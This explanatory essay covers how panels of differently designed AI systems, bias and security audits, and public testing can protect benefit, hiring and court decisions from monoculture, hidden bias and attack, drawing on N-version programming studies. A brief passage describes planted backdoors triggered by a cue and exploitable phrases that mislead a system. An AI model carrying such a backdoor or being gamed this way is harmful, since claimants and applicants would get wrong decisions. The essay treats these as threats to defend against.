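# Using several AI designs and public testing to protect consequential decisions from hidden bias and attack

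## What the safeguards are and which failures they are meant to stop

A *consequential decision* is one that materially affects a person's money, work, liberty, health or legal rights, such as whether a claimant receives a benefit, an applicant gets an interview or a defendant waits for trial in jail. The official analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 1248* (2026), a bill on automated systems in state agencies, uses the phrase in nearly the same sense, for determinations with a significant legal or other material effect.

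Public bodies and companies now use AI systems to help make consequential decisions, and there are three common proposals for keeping hidden flaws in those systems from doing harm. The first is a *panel*, in which several AI systems judge the same case and a rule combines their answers into one decision. The second is auditing. A *security audit* examines a system and its suppliers for ways to break in, alter the system or mislead it, while a *bias audit* tests whether the system treats people differently by group. The third is *public testing*, in which people outside the organizations that develop and operate the system run their own tests and report what they find.

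The argument for these measures is that one program can decide far more cases than one official. A claims examiner who dislikes a certain kind of applicant, or who takes bribes, affects only the cases they handle. If a program decides most of the cases in a jurisdiction, any flaw in it affects all of those cases, and an attacker gains far more by hacking it than by bribing one official. The law professor Eugene Volokh described this worry and early versions of all three safeguards in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019).

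### Volokh's proposal

Volokh's essay is a thought experiment about courts in which expert evaluators compare judicial opinions without knowing which ones a machine wrote. Volokh argues that if they find the program's opinions at least as persuasive as an average human judge's, society should in principle accept the program as a judge, provided it is adequately protected against hacking and similar attacks.

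Volokh starts with the risk that a program may pick up biases that nobody put there. If courts in its training data convicted 95% of black defendants and 75% of white ones, it may learn to do the same. Designers can instruct it to ignore race and can vet the data, but Volokh concedes that it might still rely on something correlated with race or sex, such as accent or vocal pitch. He therefore proposes that evaluators periodically give the program cases that differ only in a witness's demographic attributes, clearing its memory of each case before giving it the next. If the results differ, the evaluators ask the program to explain why. If the explanation does not persuade them, the developers change the program.

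Nobody can reliably run that test on a human judge, who would remember the first version of a case when shown a second with only the defendant's race changed. Human judges have hidden biases too, and Volokh thinks theirs are usually harder to identify. His standard is therefore that an AI judge has to be at least as fair as the people it replaces.

*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* recounts a study in which Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on records of 758,027 people arrested by police in New York City between 2008 and 2013, then tested it on more than 100,000 other cases. In simulation, it cut missed court dates and re-arrests by between 14.4% and 24.7% without jailing more people, and it narrowed racial disparities. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributed the judges' poorer results to a shared habit of giving the current charge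 too much weight, so that they treated dangerous defendants with minor charges as safe and safe defendants with serious charges as dangerous. Simulated results on a narrow prediction task like bail are limited evidence, but they suggest that having many human judges is less of a safeguard than it seems, because many of them make the same mistake.

Volokh grants that shared culture, schooling and methods of selection give human judges common prejudices, but he considers the danger from AI judges greater. One reason is the number of cases a single program handles. The other is that people know roughly what human error looks like and expect its effects to be modest, whereas a program might conceivably favor one side because a brief contains certain words.

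To guard against tampering, he proposes auditing the code, much as casino regulators check slot machines for back doors. The attacker could be an outsider who breaks in, a rogue designer who sells secret access, or a designer who obeys the company's own management. He admits that this safeguard has a large gap, because machine learning tends to produce decision structures that people cannot easily read. The gap matters more now than it did in 2019, since developers build many current systems on large language models, whose behaviour comes mostly from training and very little from code that an auditor could inspect.

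Publishing the source code would make a back door harder to hide. Volokh considers separately whether anyone should be able to run the program on cases of their own. With that access, an advocacy group that suspected a bias against poor litigants could test for it without having to persuade the government to run the right test, but he worries that the same access would help litigants game the system.

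The last safeguard is a panel of AI programs modeled on a jury. Volokh observes that software can copy one virtue of juries, which is that several people have to agree. Instead of picking the single best program, the legal system can choose several good ones from competing vendors and have them decide questions of fact unanimously or by supermajority. Engineers call this dissimilar redundancy, or *design diversity*. Systems built differently perform the same task, so a flaw in one need not be in the others. Running one program on several computers guards only against hardware faults. Governments might use grants or antitrust enforcement to keep several designs available, which would also provide a replacement if one design turned out to be too easy to hack.

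Volokh discusses the idea in two paragraphs and two footnotes. He offers no evidence that programs from different vendors make mistakes on different cases, though nearly all of a panel's value depends on this. He also doesn't say what happens when the programs disagree. In a criminal court, there is no conviction without agreement, but a benefits office or an employer has no such obvious default. The usual answer is to send the case to a human reviewer, which is called *escalation*.

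### Where AI takes part in such decisions now

Since January 2026, a pilot called WISeR has required advance approval for 13 medical services in six states under Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI and are paid a share of the savings. According to *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a human clinician must review every denial and CMS audits the companies. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the congressional watchdog GAO concluded that the pilot's founding document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for certain claims.

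The digital-rights group EFF obtained records through a lawsuit showing that two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. These counts do not show how many denials were wrong. EFF had also asked for any tests of the vendors' technology for accuracy or bias. When it published the first thousand or so pages, it wrote that little was known about the AI systems themselves.

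WISeR uses several vendors, but only one judges each request, so it is not a panel. Requests from New Jersey go to Genzeon, and those from Ohio go to Innovaccer. A *polyculture* is an arrangement in which different deciders rely on systems that behave differently, and WISeR is one if its vendors' systems really do. This limits how far one flaw can spread, but it gives the individual patient no second opinion.

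Hiring may be closer to the opposite arrangement, a *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems that behave alike. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports that the lead plaintiff in a California lawsuit says Workday's screening blocked him from over 100 jobs before any employer considered him. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises Workday's response in its court filings of November 2026. Workday says that it made none of the decisions, that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. Counting vendors cannot show whether this is a monoculture, because one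 flaw could count against an applicant at many employers if the plaintiffs are right, while the Workday name covers many systems that behave differently if the company is right.

Something close to Volokh's AI judge exists in private arbitration. In November 2025 the arbitration body AAA-ICDR (2025) opened an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes it as the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards, and says it was trained on more than 1,500 earlier construction awards. Use is voluntary, and a human arbitrator revises each award where necessary and confirms it. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, list judges in Colombia and the United States who have consulted AI in court work on their own initiative. They are open to that practice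 but worry about one company's product becoming dominant across the judiciary, which would bring about Volokh's monoculture without anyone having decided to appoint an AI judge.

### An invented agency and five ways it can fail

The worked example from here on is an invented agency that decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. A single AI system judges every claim and gets 5% of them wrong, so each year 5,000 people lose money they are owed or receive money they have no right to. If fifty human examiners did the same work at 2,000 claims each, one corrupt examiner could distort 2% of the year's decisions, whereas someone who altered the single AI system could distort all of them.

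Michigan comes close to this in practice. The state's health department has begun to use an AI case reader that can scan every food-benefit case before payment, though staff remain responsible for the decisions, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). An earlier automated system for unemployment claims, MiDAS, which dates from 2013, led the state to charge more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation within two years. When the state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, 93% involved no fraud. That figure is a share of accusations, not of all decisions, so it isn't directly comparable to the invented 5%, but it shows how far a single system can go wrong before anyone stops it.

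The hypothetical agency's 5,000 mistakes may have several causes. Some will be ordinary errors, where the system misreads a pay slip or overlooks a date. These errors follow no pattern by group, and nobody causes them deliberately. A panel is the safeguard against them, because a second and a third system may well read the pay slip correctly.

Learned bias can be hidden in the same total. Suppose a fifth of the claimants write in a second language, and the system gets 15% of their claims wrong, against 2.5% of everyone else's. It then makes 3,000 mistakes among 20,000 people and 2,000 among the other 80,000, so the overall error rate is still 5%. This is a *hidden bias*, a systematic tilt in decisions that ordinary use does not reveal, whether the system learned it by accident or somebody put it there. Bias audits look for it by comparing groups or by running matched cases like Volokh's.

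A weakness that applicants can exploit is different because it causes more errors once people know about it. For example, the system may have learned to associate a harmless phrase with valid claims. If an adviser notices this and sells the wording to clients, an error rate of 5% at launch rises. Security audits and public testing aim to find such weaknesses before advisers do. A panel of systems helps only if the phrase doesn't work on the others. Researchers call it *transfer* when an input made to mislead one system also misleads another.

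A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has planted in a system and that appears only when a chosen cue is present, so it may never show up in the 5%. In a demonstration that Volokh cites, a road-sign recogniser mistook a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed-limit sign. An agency could process claims for years without meeting the cue. The main safeguard is the security audit, which has to cover the suppliers too. The second is design diversity, because an attacker would have to corrupt enough of the designs to decide the vote.

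The simplest failure is an outage, in which the system or the company behind it stops working or never starts. EFF's records show that about a month before WISeR began, Innovaccer told CMS that its software lacked full functionality and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. The safeguard is Volokh's backstop, a second design that can take over. Requiring every member of a panel to answer before the panel can act makes the problem worse, because any one member can halt the work.

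How much a panel adds against the other four depends on whether its members fail separately. Systems have *independent failures* if one being wrong on a case makes another no more or less likely to be wrong on it. *Correlated failure* means that they are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be if their failures were independent. Shared training data can cause it, and so can the *specification*, the written statement of what a correct decision is, which every system on a panel is built or instructed to follow. According to an advocacy group that Route Fifty cites, MiDAS flagged any discrepancy in a claimant's data as fraud, however minor, and created discrepancies by averaging a person's whole income instead of looking at individual paychecks. If Michigan had bought systems from three vendors and given each of them those two rules, all three would have accused the same people,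 and their unanimous vote would have made the accusations look more reliable than they were.

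## Deciding between one system, a panel, and different systems for different deciders

Employers, lenders and agencies that automate decisions can all rely on one shared system, have a panel of systems vote on every case, or each run their own system. The last two options both involve several designs, so people often recommend them together, but they protect against different things. A panel can correct a mistake before the decision goes out, whereas separate systems leave the mistake in place but give the person a chance of a better result from another decider.

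Suppose that 100,000 qualified and 100,000 unqualified people all apply to the same three employers, and that each employer accepts everyone its system approves. Every system misjudges 5% of each group, and different systems make their errors independently, which is a generous assumption.

| Arrangement | Qualified people whom all three reject | Unqualified people whom at least one accepts |
|---|---|---|
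| All three share one system | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All three share one panel of three systems, which decides by majority | 725 | 725 |
| Each has a different system | 12 or 13 | 14,263 |

The panel errs only when at least two of its three members err, which happens in 0.725% of cases (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). But all three employers use the same panel, so the 725 qualified people it rejects are rejected by every employer. A shared panel is therefore still a monoculture, though more accurate than a single shared system. If each employer uses a separate system, a qualified person is rejected everywhere only when all three systems err, which happens in 0.0125% of cases (0.05³), but an unqualified person also gets three chances to be accepted by mistake.

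At the hypothetical benefits agency, claimants cannot take their claim elsewhere. If the agency divides its 100,000 claims equally among three systems, it still gets 5,000 wrong, but someone who corrupts one system can affect only a third of the claims. On a majority panel, a corrupted member could decide only the claims on which the other two disagree, about 9,500 under the same assumptions.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hiring

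People usually worry that monoculture lets one shock hit everyone at once, as a single disease can wipe out a region planted with one crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm without any shock, even if it is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has the same true value to both firms, but neither firm can observe it. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, with the same errors, while the human evaluators make their errors independently. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

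The harm falls on the firm that hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, it gets the runner-up from a list whose top candidate has gone. With its own evaluator, it would get the top candidate on a fresh list, unless the other firm had already hired that person. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which can hire its own runner-up or meet again the next day and rank the candidates afresh. If the two rankings are equally accurate, the second firm's average gain from the fresh list is

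E[(π₁ − π₂) · 1(π₁ ≠ σ₁)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two candidates on the fresh list, and σ₁ is the value of the person the first firm hired. The last factor is 1 if the two lists have different top candidates and 0 otherwise, so the gain comes entirely from cases where the top candidates differ. In those cases the fresh list's top candidate is still available and, under several common models of ranking error, is better on average than a runner-up.

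As the algorithm becomes more accurate than the evaluators, it reaches a point where a firm whose rival uses it will do equally well with either method. But a firm with its own evaluator does better if its rival also uses an evaluator, because a less accurate rival is more likely to leave a good candidate behind. At that point, both firms would therefore be better off if both kept their evaluators than if both used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than that, each firm has reason to adopt it whatever the other does, yet the two hires are worse in total than if both had kept their evaluators. Economists know this pattern from road traffic as Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone down.

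The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about 0.551 when it could have had 0.552. Under one standard model of ranking error the effect disappears, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, sharing it is better for everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. "Welfare" in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model means the total quality of the people hired, so it leaves out effects on the applicants.

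### The same person, rejected everywhere

The other main objection to monoculture is that those applicants can lose a large share of their opportunities for no good reason. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces does not normally wrong the people excluded, because applicants have no general right to a sensible decision from a private employer or lender. The moral problem begins, they argue, when one system applies the same quirk across a whole sector and keeps rejecting the same people. Such a system can still pass the usual tests of fairness between groups, since the people it misjudges may have no race, sex or age in common. Creel and Hellman would rather make decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness, than try to find and remove every arbitrary rule.

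Their argument is about fields where the decider is free to set the criteria. A benefits agency has to apply criteria set by law, so even one mistaken denial wrongs the claimant.

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) made the objection measurable. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two systems each fail 5% of people, the expected share is 0.25%, so if both fail the same 1% of people, the ratio is 4. Using credit and census data, they trained models for different prediction tasks either on the same records or on separate records from the same source. Sharing records generally raised the ratio but barely changed the models' error rates, so an agency that checked only accuracy would have missed the increase.

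Sharing a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects. In the image tests, models trained from scratch on one dataset failed together more often than models built on a shared foundation. A list of shared components is therefore a poor predictor of how similarly systems will behave.

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for the effect in real decisions. They obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. Pymetrics trains models for particular positions but reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can affect applications to several employers. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the decisions were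 independent, given the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Of those who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is also more than chance would predict, but that is only about 20 of 522 people.

The researchers also had pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models. At least 52 models rated each applicant acceptable. But when the researchers simulated applications to a more realistic range of positions, an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

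It is hard to tell how much of this comes from sharing a vendor. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of the applicants' ability, and weak applicants would collect many rejections even from employers with nothing in common. They also analyzed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed those résumés to be about equally appealing, apart from the traits under study, which removed most of the differences in applicant strength that ordinarily lead to repeated rejection. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any estimate of excess agreement depends on what the analyst assumes independence would look like.

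### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 model, has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) first point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people go without a job, however many algorithms the firms use. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because the first firm's runner-up is at the top of the shared list when the next firm hires.

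Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. A shared algorithm can rank the three in six ways. C comes last in two of them, so C's chance of not being hired is one third. If each firm has its own algorithm, there are 36 pairs of rankings. C is not hired if the first firm ranks A or B first (four of its six rankings) and the second firm ranks the other above C (three of its six). This happens in 12 of the 36 pairs, so the chance is again one third.

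The example assumes that nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. Hedden and Raghavan accept that knowing more can change the answer. If every available algorithm ranks one group or another at the bottom, a shared algorithm is more likely than separate ones to exclude a whole group. If none of them is that biased, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but separate algorithms still might through an unlucky combination of rankings.

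They also doubt that monoculture would leave the same people jobless year after year, since any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. Separate algorithms can be less responsive than a shared one. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B is not hired, and if both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B is still not hired.

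They also argue that bias may be easier to trace in a single system. Its ranking leads directly to the outcome, whereas with many algorithms the outcome also depends on how their rankings interact and on which firm hires first. This helps only if someone outside the vendor can examine the system. Bommasani and colleagues could study pymetrics because the company agreed to hand over its data.

Hedden and Raghavan concede more about accuracy. They discuss a model by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg of a large market in which each firm's algorithm scores every candidate with some error. With separate algorithms, a candidate gets a job if at least one score is above a common cutoff. As the number of firms grows, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100%, if very large errors are rare enough. With a shared algorithm, hiring is never more accurate than that one algorithm. But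 the people who get jobs are better off under a shared algorithm, because they get offers from every firm and can take their first choice. Sending more applications improves a candidate's match only when the algorithms differ, so separate algorithms favor people with the time and money to apply widely.

Hedden and Raghavan propose merging the separate algorithms into one that averages their scores, which amounts to a panel that everyone uses. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and different numbers of firms, 1,000 times each. The combined system always produced the best hires, separate systems were close behind, and an ordinary single system did somewhat worse. The combined system did best because it used every available estimate in every decision, while a firm on its own used only one. Averaging also makes gaming the system less worthwhile, since a trick that works on one component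 moves the average only a little.

This result depends on the component systems making independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan themselves call implausible for real algorithms. They also doubt that combining systems will always be practical, because it requires collecting data for every component and paying to run it.

The objection they take most seriously is that a shared system may stop learning. If it gives a good candidate a low score early on, nobody hires that person, so the system never gets the data that would correct the score. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate systems made better hires than an ordinary shared one, but a system that pooled all the separate systems' initial information did better than either.

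### When the number of places is not fixed

Much of this reply depends on scarcity. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that more people would find work with different algorithms if every firm hired everyone above a fixed score, but they answer that this assumes there are more jobs. Benefits, however, are not normally limited in number. Everyone who meets the legal conditions is entitled to payment, and when the agency wrongly refuses one claimant, no place opens up for another. The number of people who go without therefore depends directly on how many mistakes the agency makes.

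Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work, but they do discuss film awards, where one actor can win every prize. They agree that a single shared ranking would probably exclude more people there, although competition between the awards might limit the effect.

They treat lending as close to the hiring case because creditors have a roughly fixed amount to lend. This seems to overlook that a bank can turn down a sound small business and put the money into bonds or larger loans, so a shared score that is too cautious about small businesses could reduce how many of them get credit. But separate systems give bad risks several chances to get a loan, as the 14,263 unqualified people in the table show. A borrower who applies to several lenders is likely to end up with one that has overrated them, and lenders who notice this may tighten their standards for everyone.

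Even in hiring, the number of jobs filled can vary. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) models firms that all interview the same top-scoring candidates. Every applicant then gets the same answer from every firm, and the firms lose out because they are competing for the same people. The results improve greatly when firms account for this when using the shared score. Some of the damage from monoculture therefore comes from everyone following the same score in the same way, and firms can reduce it without buying another system.

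A rejected job applicant can try another employer, but a benefits claimant usually has only one agency to apply to, so the closest alternative is an appeal. If the system that refused the claim also decides the appeal on the same evidence, the claimant doesn't get an independent second decision.

### How different the available systems are

Separate systems help only if they behave differently, but if they differ too much, the outcome depends on which one happens to get the file. Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested for both problems in *Monoculture or Multiplicity* by running 50 language models on six prediction tasks, with four variations of the prompt. The models included commercial ones and open ones with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The results fell between the two extremes. The models resembled one another, but people were rarely excluded with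 no recourse. Changing the prompt alone produced some variety from a single model.

That is mildly reassuring about monoculture, but an applicant usually faces only a few systems, and a few are more likely than fifty to all be wrong at once. The disagreement between models also matters for a public agency, because if it divides claims among them, two people in the same circumstances may get different decisions. A panel avoids this by having the same models assess every claim.

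Often there is only one set of past cases to train on, and training several systems on it may not help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies when it does, and how close it can come to the protection that independent datasets give. If three systems learn from three independent datasets and each has a 20% chance of misjudging a certain person, the chance that all three do is 0.8%.

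The choice depends on what causes the mistakes. Some result from random choices in training, such as the order in which a program processes the records. Retraining with new random choices can produce a system that gets right a case the first one got wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for "replicable" methods, which usually produce the same system from different samples as long as the random choices stay the same. With these methods, the chance that every version gets the case wrong shrinks exponentially as the number of versions grows.

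Other mistakes come from the data, and retraining on the same records does little to fix them. Suppose that one claimant in 1,000 belongs to a small group whose valid claims look unusual. A random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, and every system trained on it may then reject the same valid claims. It takes about 4,600 cases to reduce that chance to 1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the chance of joint failure to γ requires the amount of data to grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ).

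The proof assumes that the records are labeled correctly. If past examiners wrongly refused the group's claims, every system would learn the same mistake from more records of the same kind.

### Which arrangement suits which decision

One shared system makes the most sense when the number of places is fixed, the deciders want much the same thing, and the system is clearly more accurate than the alternatives. It may also make sense when every available system would learn from the same limited records, since a panel would then cost more and add little. Someone must have the access and authority to correct the shared system, and people need a way to appeal that does not lead back to it.

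A panel is better suited to a single decider, such as a benefits agency, that must apply a written standard to people who cannot go elsewhere. It is worth the expense when mistakes are serious and its members fail on different cases. It does not help if the standard itself is wrong, as Michigan's rules for detecting fraud were.

Separate systems suit fields where many deciders have good reasons to want different people, especially if accepting the wrong person does little damage. Screening for interviews is a good example, because interviewing the wrong person takes about an hour of an employer's time. A bad loan does far more damage, so the case for separate systems is weaker in lending unless a shared score is shutting out many sound borrowers.

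Employers can also combine the two approaches by each running their own panel, but if they all choose from the same few vendors, the result will again be close to a monoculture. No single employer is well placed to prevent this, because it cannot see whom the others are rejecting. Even if it could, in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model it would still adopt the shared algorithm. Keeping several designs in use is therefore a job for a regulator, or for a public buyer large enough to divide its contracts.

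## Building or buying systems that really differ

Systems from three different suppliers may still share the same flaws. Software engineers learned this decades ago from *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write programs to the same specification and a vote among their outputs decides the result. Engineers hoped the teams would make different mistakes, and by the mid-1980s Airbus was already relying on a pair of such programs to control wing flaps on the A310.

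### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to take simulated radar readings, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different 200 for each, because a common set might have removed the same mistake from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

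Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed (at least one later summary gives a different number), and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog reanalysis of the data.

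Copying probably doesn't explain the shared faults, because they turned up in programs from both universities. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its results. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed these mistakes to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not to the specification.

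Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the programs were a class project, that the testing was inadequate, that the task was too small to allow much diversity, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson quote these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* and respond that their programs failed on average in only about 7 of 10,000 cases. They add that the critics' own study counted identical faults without measuring how often programs failed together, and that its 64-page specification included the algorithms to be used, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later tested 20 other programs and also rejected the assumption that programs fail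 independently.

However, the critics had a point about the development process. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes later experiments with tighter control of the specification and more testing. In one of them, no similar fault appeared in more than two of the 12 programs, and voting among three programs cut failures by a factor of about 13 on average. Bishop still concludes that developers can't assume that programs will fail independently.

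Voting also helped with the 1986 programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that an average program failed on 698 cases in a million and an average panel of three failed on 37, a 19-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the panel would have failed on about one case in a million, so assuming independence would have underestimated its failures by a factor of more than 30.

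### Some cases are harder for everyone

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. For each possible case x, they define θ(x) as the proportion of programmers whose programs would get that case wrong. If someone picks two programs at random, the chance that both fail on a random case is

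E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term, the average failure rate squared, is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second term, the variance of θ, measures how much difficulty varies from case to case. It is zero only if every case is equally hard, so any variation in difficulty makes the programs fail together more often than independent programs would.

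At the invented benefits agency, a single system gets 15% of claims from second-language writers wrong and 2.5% of the rest. Suppose that any other system the agency could buy would find the same claims hard, but that within each group its mistakes would fall at random. Two systems would then both be wrong on 500 of the 100,000 claims, compared with 250 if all claims were equally hard. A majority vote of three would give these results:

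| Claims | Mistakes by one system | Mistakes by a panel of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 from second-language writers | 3,000 (15%) | 1,215 (6.1%) |
| 80,000 from everyone else | 2,000 (2.5%) | 148 (0.18%) |
| All 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,363 |

The panel makes far fewer mistakes than one system, though nearly twice the 725 it would make if all claims were equally hard. It also widens the relative gap between the groups. Second-language writers are six times as likely as others to get a wrong decision from one system, and 33 times as likely from the panel. Voting increases errors on types of claim that most systems get wrong. If each of three systems has a 60% chance of error on such a claim, the majority has a 64.8% chance.

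### Requiring different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that every program comes from the same population of programmers, who find the same cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods. With two methods, A and B, the chance that both programs fail becomes

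E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and the programs then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the agency's second system uses payroll records instead of what claimants write. It gets 1% of second-language claims wrong and 6% of the others, so its overall error rate is also 5%. The two systems are now both wrong on only 150 claims. To benefit fully, the agency would have to send every disagreement to a person or a third system, because two systems that disagree don't produce a majority.

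Bishop describes a real case of this kind from an experiment with nuclear-protection programs. On one type of output, a fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1 and a fault in another could only produce a wrong 0, so they were never wrong together. Other pairs of faults in the same experiment caused joint failures far more often than chance would. Requiring different methods can therefore help, but does not guarantee a good result. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule that a buyer could use to choose the best mix of methods for a panel of three that decides by majority.

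In the experiments that Bishop reviews, the choice of programming language had almost no effect on which faults the programs shared. The specification mattered more, because its gaps and ambiguities led different teams to make the same wrong guesses. In a German reactor experiment, acceptance testing removed most of the ordinary coding mistakes but left many of these misunderstandings in place. The specification caused only 12 of the 104 faults, but 10 of the 18 that survived testing.

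### The same experiment with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language, using five agent systems and 23 models. After a 200-case screening, 48 programs remained. In a million random cases, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, there were 419 such cases, compared with an expected 5.

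One geometric mistake caused most of the shared failures. Two of the 15 conditions check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through all three is enormous, but a circle just wide enough to reach the outer two also contains the third.

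The pairwise results imply that 16 programs, spread across all three programming languages, failed on exactly the same cases. When both programs in a pair failed at least once, their failures were identical in 65% of pairs from the same agent system and 55% of pairs from different agent systems. Using different programming languages made about as little difference.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller set of failures, where the specification allowed two ways of comparing angles that give different answers in borderline cases. It fits the circle mistake less well, because the specification was clear about what to calculate and the programs calculated something else.

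The researchers then tried all 17,296 possible panels of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a panel. But one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting that one program. If two members of a panel had made the circle mistake, their wrong answer won the vote, and the panel failed on the same 419 cases.

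### Comparing a panel with the best single system

An average program is a poor standard of comparison because sensible buyers don't pick systems at random. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, 27 of the 48 programs never failed in a million tests. A buyer who could run the same tests could keep one of those programs and do as well as the best panels, at about a third of the running cost.

It is hard to identify a reliable program through testing. A program that fails 419 times in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, and it takes about 7,100 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. The researchers also had a reference program to supply the right answers, whereas a benefits agency has to pay experts to work out the correct decision on each test claim. A panel is worth more when such testing is too expensive. It can also protect against tampering and outages,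 which a single system cannot do however well it scores.

A larger study in July 2026 gives more reason to compare the two. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 contest problems, in five programming languages and with three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests, then formed voting panels from the rest. Panels of three achieved 43% of the improvement that voting would have produced if failures were independent, and panels of five achieved 44%. The proportion of fully correct results rose from 88% for single programs to 90% with panels of three and 91% with panels of five.

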